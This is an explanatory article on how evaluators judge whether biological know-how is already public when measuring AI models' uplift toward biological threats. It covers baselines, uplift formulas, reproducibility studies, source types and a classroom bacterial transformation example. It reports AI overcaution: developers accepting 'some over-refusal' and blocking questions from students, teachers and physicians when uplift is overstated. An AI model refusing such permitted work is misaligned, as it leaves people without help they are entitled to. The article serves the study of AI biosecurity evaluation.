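# Judging what biological know-how is already freely available in the scientific literature

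## What does it mean to say that biological know-how is already available?

Biological know-how is the knowledge a person needs to carry out a laboratory procedure, rather than facts about the procedure. Scientists publish a great deal of it in journal articles, textbooks and protocols (step-by-step written instructions), and the firms that sell laboratory supplies publish more. How much of it is public has become a safety question because of large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. When a model gives a detailed and correct answer about a laboratory procedure, someone has to decide whether the user could already have got the same information without it. The answer adds little danger if the same user would have found it in ten minutes, however alarming it looks, but it may add more if the user could never have put it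 together alone, even if every fact in it is decades old.

In April 2026 The New York Times reported on chatbot conversations that had alarmed several biosecurity experts. According to The Star's reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a Google spokesperson replied that the company's biologists had found the conversations with its Gemini model to contain publicly available information that was not harmful. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, defended the Claude model on other grounds, saying there is an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need in order to act. A critic could accept both replies and still ask how far the same user would have got with a search engine.

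### Public baseline and uplift

The public baseline is what a given kind of person could find out or do with public sources and no help from the AI model being judged. Uplift is how much the model improves that person's results over this baseline. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use the word in much the same way, for a gain attributable to the model "relative to public tools alone" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The related term marginal risk refers to the harm that may follow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines it as the additional risk a technology poses to society, relative to older technologies or some other reference point.

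Evaluators can express uplift in two ways, where P is a probability:

Difference = P(success with model and public tools) − P(success with public tools alone)

Ratio = P(success with model and public tools) ÷ P(success with public tools alone)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of beginners complete a fiddly classroom procedure using only public tools, and 9% complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 3 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If an evaluator never tests the first group and guesses that 1% would have succeeded, the evaluator will report an uplift of 8 points, or a factor of 9, for the same model and users.

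A wrong estimate of the baseline distorts the ratio most when the baseline is low, as it tends to be for difficult laboratory work. If the true figures were 60% and 63%, an evaluator who underestimated the baseline by the same five points would report a ratio of about 1.15 instead of 1.05, too small an error to alarm anyone. A ratio also doesn't show how many people succeed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The same multiple would lift a group from 5% to about 21%, or from 20% to about 83%. Gupta and colleagues use differences instead, and call uplift material only if it passes a statistical test and amounts to at least a tenth of the scale in use. On a scale from 0 to 100% that means ten points, so even the mistaken 8-point difference in the classroom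 example would fall short, although the same result sounds alarming when reported as "nine times".

Both formulas also depend on what counts as success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that evaluators separately measure acquiring information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A model might help a good deal with planning but hardly at all with physical execution, and a single figure for "biology" would hide that difference.

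### Five tests of availability

"Available" can mean at least five things, and people who disagree about a model's answer often have different meanings in mind. The scale below is an informal aid, not an industry standard. It uses the example of the onion root squash, a school exercise in which students soften the tip of an onion root in dilute acid, stain it and press it flat under a thin glass cover slip to see dividing cells through a microscope.

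| Test | What it takes to pass | An onion-root example |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Someone has made the information public | An old thesis gives good timings for the acid, but its title concerns another plant and no ordinary search brings it up |
| Findable | The person in question can locate it | A journal article tops the search results, but a beginner cannot decode its units and abbreviations |
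| Readable | The person can understand it | A plain worksheet explains each step and omits how long the root stays in the acid |
| Complete | Nothing the person needs is missing | A full guide includes the advice to press straight down, and the beginner still smears the first six slides |
| Usable | The person can carry out the procedure | After an afternoon beside a teacher, the beginner gets clear slides |

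In every row except the last, the information passes that row's test but fails the next one. Tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and seldom write down, separates the last two rows. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which some participants had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, others had the internet alone, and both groups attempted a common but complex procedure at a real bench. The researchers tested bench work because there is a wide gap between describing laboratory work and doing it, especially for people without the relevant training.

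On this scale, Google's reply to the newspaper establishes that the information was published, and perhaps that it was findable. Sanderford's remark is about completeness and usability, so the two companies were answering different questions.

### A person, a time limit and a date

Looking at a document can settle only the first of these tests. A protocol that skips a step every trained biologist knows is complete for a biologist but not for a novice. So even a thorough search of the literature can't establish the public baseline, which depends on what kind of person is doing the work, how long they work, and the date.

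AI companies have had to define what counts as already available when writing their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, finds that its members' policies share a core threshold, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Anthropic's version, as the brief reproduces it, specifies a person with a basic background in science or engineering, some funding and no specialised expertise at the outset. It sets a time limit of one year and uses online resources as they stood in 2023 for the comparison.

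Each of these, including time, can change the baseline even when the published literature stays the same. In the trial behind OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), participants worked in five-hour sessions. Someone with a year could take a course, fail, ask on a forum and try again, so the baseline measured in five hours is probably lower than the one Anthropic's policy describes. The effect on uplift is harder to guess, because the extra months would also help people who have the model.

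The choice of person matters at least as much. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave each cohort its own internet-only group, who could use the web but not the model under test. Gupta and colleagues required their biology novices to have completed at least one college course in a relevant life science but no degree in the field. Zhang collected internet-only scores from both experts and novices on four sets of questions, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. That comparison doesn't measure uplift for either group, because the novices had models and the experts didn't.

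The higher a group's baseline, the less it can improve in relative terms. A group with a baseline of 80% can improve by at most 1.25 times, because it cannot exceed 100%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states and similarly well-resourced groups may likewise gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much. It adds that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for groups with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced equipment, and concludes that evaluators should report uplift separately for each kind of user.

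### Gathered facts, inferences and new information

So far we have considered how much a model helps. We also need to distinguish between three kinds of information it may have given the user, and to name each one.

Suppose a student copies onto one page the acid timing for the onion root from a worksheet, the strength of the stain from a supplier's leaflet and the pressing technique from a teachers' forum. This is aggregation, which means bringing together published facts without adding a conclusion of one's own. Now suppose the leaflet gives 50 °C as the temperature at which the stain fades, and the manual for the classroom slide-warmer gives 55 °C as its lowest setting. No source warns against drying these slides on that warmer, but anyone with both documents can work it out by inference from public facts. New information is a correct statement that nobody has published and that a competent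 specialist could not readily infer from published work, such as a teacher's private discovery that one variety of onion yields twice as many dividing cells as the rest. This definition depends heavily on the word "readily", because one specialist may miss what another sees at once.

People often argue that language models give no uplift because they provide no new information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US government commission's January 2024 conclusion that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon, because they provided no new information beyond what was on the internet. The conclusion may well have been right about the models of that time, but it doesn't follow from the lack of new information. A good textbook contains almost nothing new and still improves its readers' results, because it makes published facts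 easier to find, easier to read and more nearly complete. Gupta and colleagues start from the concern that a model may reduce "the time, skill, judgment, or tacit knowledge" that a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan, which a model could do just by aggregating that information.

Information does not necessarily help a novice just because it is unpublished, either. A novice might get new information from a model about the final step of a procedure, but it provides no uplift if the novice always fails at the second step.

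### Wider access and novel threats

OpenAI's 2024 study also distinguished two ways a general-purpose model could add to biological risk: it could widen access to threats that specialists already know about, or it could help create novel ones. The company chose to measure access first. It reasoned that language models at the time were best at working with existing text, and that they were unlikely to help with novel threats before they sped up information-gathering about known ones. The trial therefore compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone, and found gains too small to be statistically significant. Specialists gave each answer separate marks for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the tacit detail needed to perform them), and innovation.

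The distinction between access and novelty is independent of the one between public and new information, though the two are easy to confuse. Access and novelty describe the thing a person is trying to make, while aggregation, inference and new information describe statements. An unpublished tip about onion slides is new information about a very old exercise. Conversely, a student team could use only published facts to put two well-documented pigment genes into a harmless laboratory bacterium and get a colour nobody has seen before.

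An evaluator can start to set the baseline for a known procedure by searching the literature. A novel design has no published instructions to find, so the baseline is whatever a capable person would have devised with public tools. Company policies partly reflect this difference. Microsoft's "high" risk level, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, covers a meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person working on a known threat, or to an expert with doctoral training working on a novel one.

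### Setting the baseline too low or too high

An evaluator who sets the baseline too low credits the model with things the user would have found anyway. The extreme case is having no baseline at all, which is Peppin and colleagues' criticism of a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues. In that exercise, students without scientific training questioned chatbots, and no comparison group used the internet alone. Such a test can show that a model will discuss a subject, but it cannot measure uplift. When uplift is overstated, developers block questions from students, teachers and physicians, and spend effort guarding material available in any university library. Sanderford acknowledged part of this problem when describing Anthropic's strict refusal settings for biology, under which the company accepts "some over-refusal" for the sake of caution.

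Setting the baseline too high means assuming people have knowledge they could not in practice have reached, usually by treating everything published as usable. A developer could then release, without safeguards, a model that does help them. OpenAI argued that in this field missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and that the usual statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms. That seems right for catastrophic harms, and more so for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and no developer can recall them.

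A baseline can also rise over time if it includes other AI models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models, because a model that merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk. It also notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this kind. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope, in which developers accept steadily more dangerous models because each is only slightly worse than those already in circulation. As a hypothetical example, if 6% of novices succeed without AI and three successive models raise the figure to 8%, 10% and 12%, each release adds only 2 points, but by the third the original rate has doubled. Comparison with the previous model is a fair way to measure what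 one release adds, but it understates the cumulative effect of AI.

### Who has to make the judgement

Evaluators need a baseline of what is already available before they can design a comparison group, and developers need one to decide what a model should refuse and whether to release it. Outside AI, journal editors face a similar problem when they ask whether a manuscript's methods section would let readers use information that was previously published but not usable.

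Regulators now need an answer to this question too, because it has entered the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes any risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source, unless that source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same exclusion. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common template emerging across the three states.

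Because the wording excludes foundation models as sources, a developer cannot point to a rival's chatbot as proof that something was already public. The definitions in the Californian and New York acts do not explain "publicly accessible" or "substantially similar form". If a model gathers twenty facts from twenty obscure papers into one clear page, it adds no new information, but a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that page is similar in form to the papers.

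## What do papers, protocols, textbooks and supplier documents contain, and what do they leave out?

Public documents about laboratory work differ mainly in their intended readers. A researcher describes an experiment for other researchers, a textbook author explains it to students, and a supplier writes for a customer who has just bought the product. Each leaves out what those readers presumably know or don't need. To estimate a public baseline, an evaluator needs to know what each kind of document usually contains and how far one kind fills the gaps in another.

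### Research papers

Scientists write the methods section of a paper for specialists in their field, who want to judge whether the findings are sound and may want to build on them. The section usually gives the organism, the main materials, the techniques and the order of the main steps. It tends to leave out routine handling that any trained person would know, the reasons for choosing one setting over another, and failed attempts.

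Researchers rate methods sections poorly as instructions. *A survey of researchers' methods sharing practices and priorities* (LaFlamme, Harney and Hrynaszkiewicz, 2024) covered 997 active researchers. Of those in biology and the life sciences, 70% agreed that methods sections in their field are usually adequate for evaluating findings, but only 39% thought them adequate for reusing a method in a different context, and 32% for reproducing results. A broader sample might have given slightly higher ratings, because the survey recruited partly among users of protocols.io, a website for sharing protocols, and people who had published detailed methods gave lower ratings than people who hadn't.

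### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

Between 2013 and 2020, a large project tried to repeat key experiments from influential cancer papers published from 2010 to 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles it met. The team selected 193 experiments from 53 papers, 50 of which were from the Nature, Cell and Science families of journals. They planned to write a full protocol for each experiment and have it peer reviewed before starting lab work.

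The team could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments without asking the original authors for clarification. About half the experiments (94) needed little or some clarification, 60 needed a moderate amount, 29 needed a lot and 10 an extreme amount. In one of the mildest cases, the paper left out catalogue numbers, the density of the cells at one stage and some instrument settings. In one of the worst, it also left out the number of cells used and the exact days of the measurements.

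The original authors were extremely or very helpful for 41% of the experiments when the team wrote to them, and unhelpful or silent for 32%. Some tracked down former colleagues and sent more than the team had asked for. One answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". Helpfulness was only weakly correlated (−0.20) with how much clarification the team needed. For 136 experiments, the team needed materials that no company or repository supplied, and the original authors offered to share them for 94 of these.

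The team needed to know the size of the original effect to decide how many samples a fair repeat would need, but the necessary data were public for just 4 of the 193 experiments. This lack of data is a serious problem for anyone checking a scientific claim, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to carry out the procedure.

The project repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. The other 143 experiments were not necessarily too poorly described to attempt. The team dropped 96 before submitting a plan for review. In some cases authors declined to share materials or the legal agreements for sending them dragged on, and the team gave up some viable experiments so that it could finish others. Another ten were dropped during peer review, 11 never started, and 26 were started but not completed. The project ended up costing about $53,000 per experiment, and the whole process took an average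 of 197 weeks, or nearly four years.

### Repeating a result and getting a procedure to work

The project's task was stricter than the one most users of a method face, so these figures don't show that the know-how is absent from the literature. A team testing a published claim has to match the original materials, timings and measurements closely, since any difference could explain a different result. Someone who only wants a procedure to work can use a similar reagent, change the timing and try again.

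The team's handling of gaps supports this. One paper lacked a detailed protocol for growing tumours in mice, so the replicating laboratory followed its own standard approach. For another paper, the original authors agreed to share a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but the paperwork was still unfinished after more than a year. The team remade the plasmid itself, which took extra time and money. The project's scoring counts both papers as incomplete, but trained people got past the gap in each case.

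A Brazilian project comes closer to a direct test, because its laboratories worked without help from the original authors. eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, an interview with the coordinating team, describes how the organisers turned each article into a draft protocol full of gaps. Three laboratories filled the gaps independently, producing three different protocols for the same experiment. Of 180 planned repeats, 143 yielded data, so laboratories could usually get from an incomplete article to a finished experiment, at least with the common methods the project chose. A committee later excluded about a third of the repeats for faults such as departures from the protocol, and fewer than half of the original findings held up by any criterion the team used. The organisers tried to separate failures to get a method working from failures to find the same result, but they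 admit that some technical problems became apparent only after the results were in.

All these laboratories had trained staff, and neither project included novices. Their experience is evidence of what experts can do with an incomplete paper, but beginners may not be able to fill the same gaps. The cancer experiments were also recent and ambitious, so there were few other accounts of them to consult. With an established technique, a reader who finds one description unclear can look up another. A 1951 article on a protein method, for example, has over 350,000 citations, the most of any publication in the Web of Science database, according to FEBS Network's *A good protocol can save hours in the lab*.

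The project also suggests that a complete protocol may not be enough. When bench work began, the team had detailed, peer-reviewed protocols and often the original materials, but 51 of the 76 experiments it started (67%) needed changes during the work. Laboratories made all the necessary changes in 21 of those 51 cases and none in 12. One group never got enough of its cells to carry a particular gene, despite new materials and advice from the original authors, and eventually stopped. Errington and colleagues cannot say whether such failures came from a flaw in the original finding, an unnoticed mistake by the replicating laboratory, or some condition that nobody had recognised as important.

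The sociologist Harry Collins has long argued that researchers are wrong to expect to reproduce a study just by following its instructions. Psychologists interviewed for *Replication After Collins* began their replications with that expectation, and one planned to work "completely by the book". On the five-test scale, they were assuming that anything complete is also usable.

Published findings can also be wrong or exaggerated. The Center for Open Science, which ran the cancer project with the company Science Exchange, reports that effects in the repeated experiments were on average 85% smaller than in the originals. A person who follows a paper faithfully and gets a disappointing result may have made no mistake.

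### Borrowed methods and unnamed materials

Many authors save space by citing an earlier paper instead of describing a method, often with the phrase "as described previously". Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut citations in the methods section*, examined 815 papers from March 2020 and found at least one possible or probable citation of this kind in 90% of the biology papers, 92% of the psychiatry papers and 96% of the neuroscience papers. They then followed every such citation in 15 papers.

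In many cases the reviewers found more information in the cited source. In others the reference was wrong, the link was dead or the source was behind a paywall. Some papers cited a whole textbook without giving a chapter or page. Some cited papers contained no more detail than the paper that cited them, and others cited a still earlier paper, so the reviewers had to follow a chain of citations. The median age of the oldest source cited in place of a description in a paper ranged from 9 to 24 years, depending on the field and on how clearly the citation served that purpose, and laboratories may have changed their practice since.

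Between 55% and 60% of the papers had some methodological information in a supplement, but the reviewers thought it was rarely detailed and often consisted of tables, such as lists of DNA sequences. Readers also can't search specifically for supplements that contain a good protocol.

When a paper describes its method by citing earlier papers, all the steps may be public even though no single document contains them. A specialist may go straight to the right paper, but a beginner has to recognise that something is missing, follow the citations, and decide which of several versions the authors used.

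Papers are also vague about materials. Vasilevsky, Brush and colleagues (2013), in *On the reproducibility of science*, took 238 articles and tried to identify 1,703 materials and organisms from the text, its references, public databases and suppliers' catalogues. They succeeded for 922, or 54%. (The article's abstract gives 54% as the share they could not identify, which contradicts its own results.) The rate varied widely by type:

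| Type of material | Share the curators could identify |
|---|---|
| Short sequences for switching genes off | 83% |
| Laboratory organisms | 77% |
| Antibodies | 44% |
| Cell lines | 43% |
| DNA constructs, such as plasmids carrying an added gene | 25% |

The standard was again demanding. If a paper named a widely used cell line without giving its source, the curators counted the line as unidentifiable, because copies of the same line diverge genetically as different laboratories grow them. That is sensible when the aim is to repeat a result, but a laboratory that just needed cells of that type could order them by name.

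The study's curators also looked at 17 papers from a single neuroscience laboratory and could identify 44% of the antibodies and 47% of the organisms. With the laboratory's internal notes, they could identify every one. The researchers had recorded the information carefully but hadn't published it. For an outsider, the effect is much the same as if the knowledge were tacit.

Papers in journals with stringent reporting requirements did no better than the rest. This evidence is old, and many journals have since adopted standard identifiers for materials. Still, *The Antibody Registry*, a later article on a public catalogue of antibodies, repeats the estimate that about half of researchers give too little information to identify the antibodies they used.

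### How many papers are free to read

Someone without access to a university library may be able to read only the abstract of a paper published behind a paywall. According to the *OA Dashboard* of STM, the trade association of academic publishers, 44% of the 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers of 2025 were free to read immediately in their final version. Another 6% were free in some other way, for example as a manuscript in a repository, which brings the total to about half across all subjects. *Embracing the Complexity of '100% OA'*, from OASPA, an association of open-access publishers, puts the share already above half in 2023. The two associations evidently count differently, but both report that growth has slowed.

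Open-access figures for new papers overstate what a reader can get for free when the methods are in older papers. STM's *Uptake of Open Access (OA)* puts the share of papers available only by subscription at 70% in 2014 and 54% in 2024. If a 2024 article says a method was done "as described previously" and cites a 2014 paper, the older paper is therefore less likely to be free than the newer one, unless someone has since posted a free copy. The supplement may also be harder to get than the paper, because repositories and interlibrary loans don't always include it.

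### Protocol journals and repositories

Protocol articles are meant for people who intend to do the work. They list materials, number the steps, give quantities and times, and often include warnings and advice on what to do when a step fails. *Promoting reusable and open methods and protocols (PRO-MaP) can improve methodological reporting* (Leite, Brooke and colleagues, 2024) points out that setting a method out step by step makes it easier for authors to notice what they have left out. In running prose it is easy to write "we washed the cells" without saying how often or in what.

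Protocol journals send articles to reviewers and give authors a publication credit, but the text does not change after publication. Researchers using a repository such as protocols.io can post a new version when their practice changes, or adapt somebody else's protocol and publish the variant. Each version has its own permanent identifier. Quality is uneven because almost anyone can upload a protocol. Editors and repository staff also face the disputed question of whether some protocols are too sensitive to publish.

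Most protocol authors write for colleagues. They may explain an unusual step in detail but assume that the reader can already work without contaminating a sample, use a pipette accurately and tell healthy cells from sick ones. Some do write for beginners. *Most Read Protocols*, which lists Bio-protocol's most viewed articles, includes a step-by-step guide to gene-activity data for researchers with no background in bioinformatics, with more than 10,000 views. But that guide covers computer work, where a beginner can copy a command exactly, which isn't possible with a hand movement described on a page.

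The larger limitation is that many detailed methods are not shared publicly. In LaFlamme and colleagues' survey, a third of researchers had publicly shared detailed methods outside an ordinary methods section in the previous five years, while 56% had shared them privately on request. So a good deal of written know-how is available to fellow scientists who ask for it but can't be found through a web search. Rates per paper are much lower, with the open-access publisher PLOS finding that only about 8% of research articles in its journals shared a protocol between 2019 and mid-2023.

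Funders can get authors to share more of their protocols by requiring it. *From policy to practice* describes how the research funder ASAP required its teams to link their manuscripts to recipe-style protocols. The share of protocols they made available rose from 13% in the first version of a manuscript to 53% in the second. Most authors had believed that their methods section already contained enough information, perhaps because they knew the procedures so well.

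### Textbooks, laboratory manuals, theses and patents

Textbooks teach students why a technique works. They are the best source for principles, vocabulary and the reasons behind a sequence of steps. They seldom give enough detail for anyone to perform the procedure, so they are easy to undervalue in a search for protocols. But a beginner who has learned from a textbook what a step is for can often make sense of a terse protocol that would otherwise be meaningless.

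Professional laboratory manuals are collections of procedures for people who already work in a laboratory, with quantities, variants and notes on common failures. Teaching manuals use forgiving procedures, explain each step and describe the expected result, but they are written for classes where a teacher or technician has prepared the solutions, checked the equipment and will be in the room. The preparation notes, if they exist, are often in a separate guide for teachers.

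Doctoral students write theses for examiners and have far more space than a journal allows, so a thesis can contain full recipes, early versions of a method and failed attempts that never appeared in a paper. Theses can be very hard to find, and their quality depends on the student and the supervisor. Leite and colleagues recommend that universities make detailed protocols a thesis requirement, which suggests that theses don't reliably include them now.

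Patents are free to search, and patent law generally requires applicants to disclose enough for a skilled person in the field, though not necessarily a novice, to carry out the invention. Applicants have reason to describe an invention broadly, so they may list wide ranges of conditions without saying which one works best. In the United States, they may also include examples they have predicted but never performed. A patent can be very informative about what a product contains and how its parts fit together, but it is a less dependable guide to everyday practice. Companies can also keep later refinements as trade secrets, which some of LaFlamme and colleagues' respondents mentioned as a barrier.

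### Suppliers' documents and teaching videos

Suppliers' manuals tend to be the most explicit documents in ordinary biology, because a customer whose experiment fails may ask for a refund. A typical kit manual gives the volumes, temperatures and times for that kit, explains how to store each component, and ends with a table of faults and likely causes. A product sheet is shorter and lists details such as concentration, purity and expiry date. Suppliers mostly leave out commercially sensitive information. A manual may refer to "Buffer 2" without listing its ingredients, for example, so the reader doesn't learn how to do the procedure without the kit.

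These documents also go out of date quickly. Vasilevsky and colleagues noted that companies discontinue products or sell them off, so a catalogue number in an old paper may no longer lead to the product. A complete protocol can become incomplete within five years if it depends on a kit that is later discontinued.

Videos show visual details that are hard to describe in writing, such as how far to tilt a tube, how vigorously to shake it, and how cloudy a "cloudy" sample looks. JoVE's *what a 7 year replication project says about your lab* argues that written methods leave procedural details open to interpretation and that film can show setup, timing and technique more directly. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement, and JoVE's business is publishing such videos. Videos also leave things out. Editors cut the waiting and the failed takes, a camera can't convey resistance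 or temperature, and an experienced demonstrator may not mention the small correction that makes the procedure work.

### Putting a plasmid into a harmless bacterium

A standard classroom exercise shows how the sources fit together. Students get a safe laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* to take up a plasmid carrying an antibiotic resistance gene. They then spread the bacteria on a jelly containing that antibiotic, where only those with the plasmid should grow into visible colonies. The 2025 pilot study with ChatGPT o1 used a similar task.

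In a research paper the whole exercise may take up half a sentence, naming the plasmid and the strain. A specialist needs no more than that. A beginner would have to assemble the rest from elsewhere:

| What the beginner needs | Best public source | What that source tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The principle | A textbook, which explains how bacteria take up DNA and why the antibiotic reveals which ones have done so | Amounts and times |
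| The steps | A teaching manual or an online protocol: chill the cells with the plasmid, warm them briefly, let them recover, spread them on the jelly | Preparation that a teacher or technician did beforehand |
| The quantities | The supplier's manual for those particular cells | Which figures are critical and which are merely convenient |
| Fault-finding | The supplier's troubleshooting table, or comments under an online protocol | How to tell which of several possible causes applies |
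| A sense of normal results | Photographs in a teaching manual, a video, and the yield on the product sheet | How much ordinary results vary |

Every row has a public source, and none of the sources is obscure. The exercise would pass the first two tests of availability easily, and the third and fourth with patience. Most of the remaining difficulty is in the last two rows.

Take the yield. Suppliers express it as the number of colonies per microgram of plasmid DNA:

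Yield = colonies counted ÷ micrograms of DNA spread on the plate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier's product sheet lists a yield of 1,000,000 colonies per microgram of plasmid. A student spreads bacteria that received 0.001 micrograms, expects 1,000 colonies and counts 150, which is 85% below the listed yield. But the supplier's staff tested fresh cells with a plasmid chosen for the purpose, and the student needed only one good colony carrying the plasmid. An experienced person would move on, while a beginner may spend a week looking for a mistake.

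A good teaching manual includes the control plates that troubleshooting depends on. Bacteria that received no plasmid should not grow on the antibiotic, and if they do, the antibiotic has probably lost its strength. The same bacteria should cover a plate without antibiotic, and if that plate is bare, the cells were probably dead before the student began. A beginner who skips these plates to save materials will still have the supplier's list of possible causes, but won't be able to tell which one applies.

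If a plate stays in the incubator too long, tiny colonies can appear in a ring around a large one. With some antibiotics, the resistant bacteria in the large colony destroy the drug nearby, and bacteria without the plasmid start to grow there. Biologists call these satellite colonies, and suppliers' troubleshooting pages explain them well. A student who finds the tiny colonies odd can look them up in a few minutes, but anyone who assumes they carry the plasmid has no reason to search and may pick one for the next experiment.

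## How do specialists check whether something was already public, and do they agree?

To check whether an AI model's answer about the bacterial exercise was already public, a specialist has to trace each statement in it to a source. For a school exercise, this is mostly routine library work. For sensitive research, official guidance tells reviewers to ask whether information is new but doesn't explain how to find out. People who have argued publicly about whether information was new have seldom shown their searches.

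### What reviewers already ask

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use research, meaning beneficial research whose results someone could misuse. Its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, which comes from a 2007 report, is one of the more detailed public lists of questions for researchers and editors to consider before they publish. The questions include whether the information is novel, whether someone would have to combine it with other information to do harm, and, if so, whether that other information is already available. They also cover how much technical skill misuse would take and how soon it could happen.

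The second question shows that the board had thought about aggregation, and the third comes close to the usability test. But the board doesn't define "novel" or suggest where to search or for how long. It also suggests that an institution could turn the points into checkboxes with a signature line, which a busy reviewer could use to tick "not novel" from memory.

Some guidance leaves out the question of whether information is already public. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is for organisations that fund research. It tells them to ask whether malicious people could repurpose the knowledge a project generates, and whether a safer experiment could yield the same information, but not whether that information is already public. The omission is understandable because funders decide before the results exist, and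 most of the questions concern accidents with living organisms. Funders should also check that researchers have a plan for handling sensitive findings before publication. The guidance doesn't cover proposals for AI-enabled biological design, for which NTI is preparing a separate framework.

### A check in seven steps

None of these documents contains a full search procedure, so the one below is reconstructed from reviewers' questions, the design of AI trials and ordinary library practice.

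1. Split the answer into separate claims, each short enough to be true or false by itself.
2. Fix the kind of person, the time limit and the cut-off date for sources.
3. Search each type of source: papers and their supplements, protocol repositories, textbooks, teaching manuals, theses, patents, suppliers' documents, videos and forums. Begin with the words that person would use, then try technical ones.
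4. Record how long each claim took to find, and which technical terms the search needed.
5. Verify that the source is correct, preferably against another source that did not copy from it.
6. Sort each correct claim as published (if a single source states it), aggregated, inferred or new, and mark the rest as wrong.
7. Have a second specialist repeat steps 3 to 6 without seeing the first verdicts.

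Step 2 is documented practice, at least in AI companies' policies and trials. Parts of steps 3 and 6 are documented too, because NSABB asks about novelty and about combining information. Step 5 has partial precedents. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information, which excludes false claims. OpenAI's specialists also marked participants' answers for accuracy. Using several reviewers is documented, but hiding their verdicts from each other is reconstructed here, as are splitting the answer, timing the search and noting its vocabulary. Medical researchers doing systematic reviews do often have two people screen papers independently, though.

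The RAND team also used a technique that would strengthen step 3. When they searched the literature for ideas about disclosure policy, they worked with a librarian and chose "sentinel citations", known documents that any adequate search must retrieve. The search returned 438 peer-reviewed publications and 104 other documents. A specialist checking an AI answer could likewise list a few documents known to exist and see whether the search finds them. If it doesn't, the specialist needs better search terms before concluding that anything is unpublished.

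### Ten claims about a classroom exercise

Suppose a student has put a plasmid into harmless *E. coli*, got a disappointing plate, and asked an AI model how to improve the result. The answer contains ten claims, which a specialist checks on behalf of someone who has finished school biology but has no laboratory training. The specialist uses sources that were online on 1 September 2026, allows 15 minutes for each search, and ignores the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. The answer, the times and the verdicts are invented.

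| Claim in the answer | Minutes, in the student's words | Minutes, in technical words | Term that helped | First verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the cells on ice until the warming step | 2 | 1 | None needed | Published |
| 2. Warm them at 42 °C for as long as their own manual says | 3 | 1 | Heat shock | Published |
| 3. Tiny colonies around a large one probably lack the plasmid | 4 | 1 | Satellite colonies | Published |
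| 4. Don't refreeze leftover cells | Not found | 2 | Competent cells | Published |
| 5. Store the cells at −80 °C, the plasmid at −20 °C and the plates in a refrigerator | 12 | 5 | Competent cells | Aggregated |
| 6. A materials list with amounts of cells, plasmid and antibiotic | Not found | 9 | Working concentration | Aggregated |
| 7. Expect about 100 colonies | Not found | 4 | Transformation efficiency | Inferred |
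| 8. The next lesson is two days away, so ask the technician to take the plates out tomorrow morning | 10 | 6 | Satellite colonies | Inferred |
| 9. Chill the glass spreading beads to get about a third more colonies | Not found | Not found | None | New |
| 10. If the plate without antibiotic is bare, the antibiotic has lost its strength | 5 | 2 | Control plate | Wrong |

Claim 4 is in every supplier's manual, but a student who searches for advice on refreezing bacteria gets pages about food hygiene. The answer comes up at once if the search includes "competent", the word biologists use for cells that are ready to take up DNA.

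Claim 7 takes a little arithmetic. The supplier's product sheet gives a yield of 1,000,000 colonies per microgram of plasmid, and the class worksheet has students add 0.001 micrograms and spread a tenth of the mixture:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100 colonies

No document gives the figure of 100 for this class, so the specialist records it as an inference. Claim 10 is wrong because a lack of growth on a plate without antibiotic suggests that the cells were dead. A student who believed the claim would order fresh antibiotic and fail again.

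Claim 9 is harder to classify because the specialist finds no source for it, so it could be either new or false. A teacher tries the beads on twenty plates, the chilled ones seem to help, and the specialist marks the claim as new. Nobody should test a dangerous procedure this way, so in a real evaluation of a hazardous subject, some claims would have to stay in a category such as "new or wrong".

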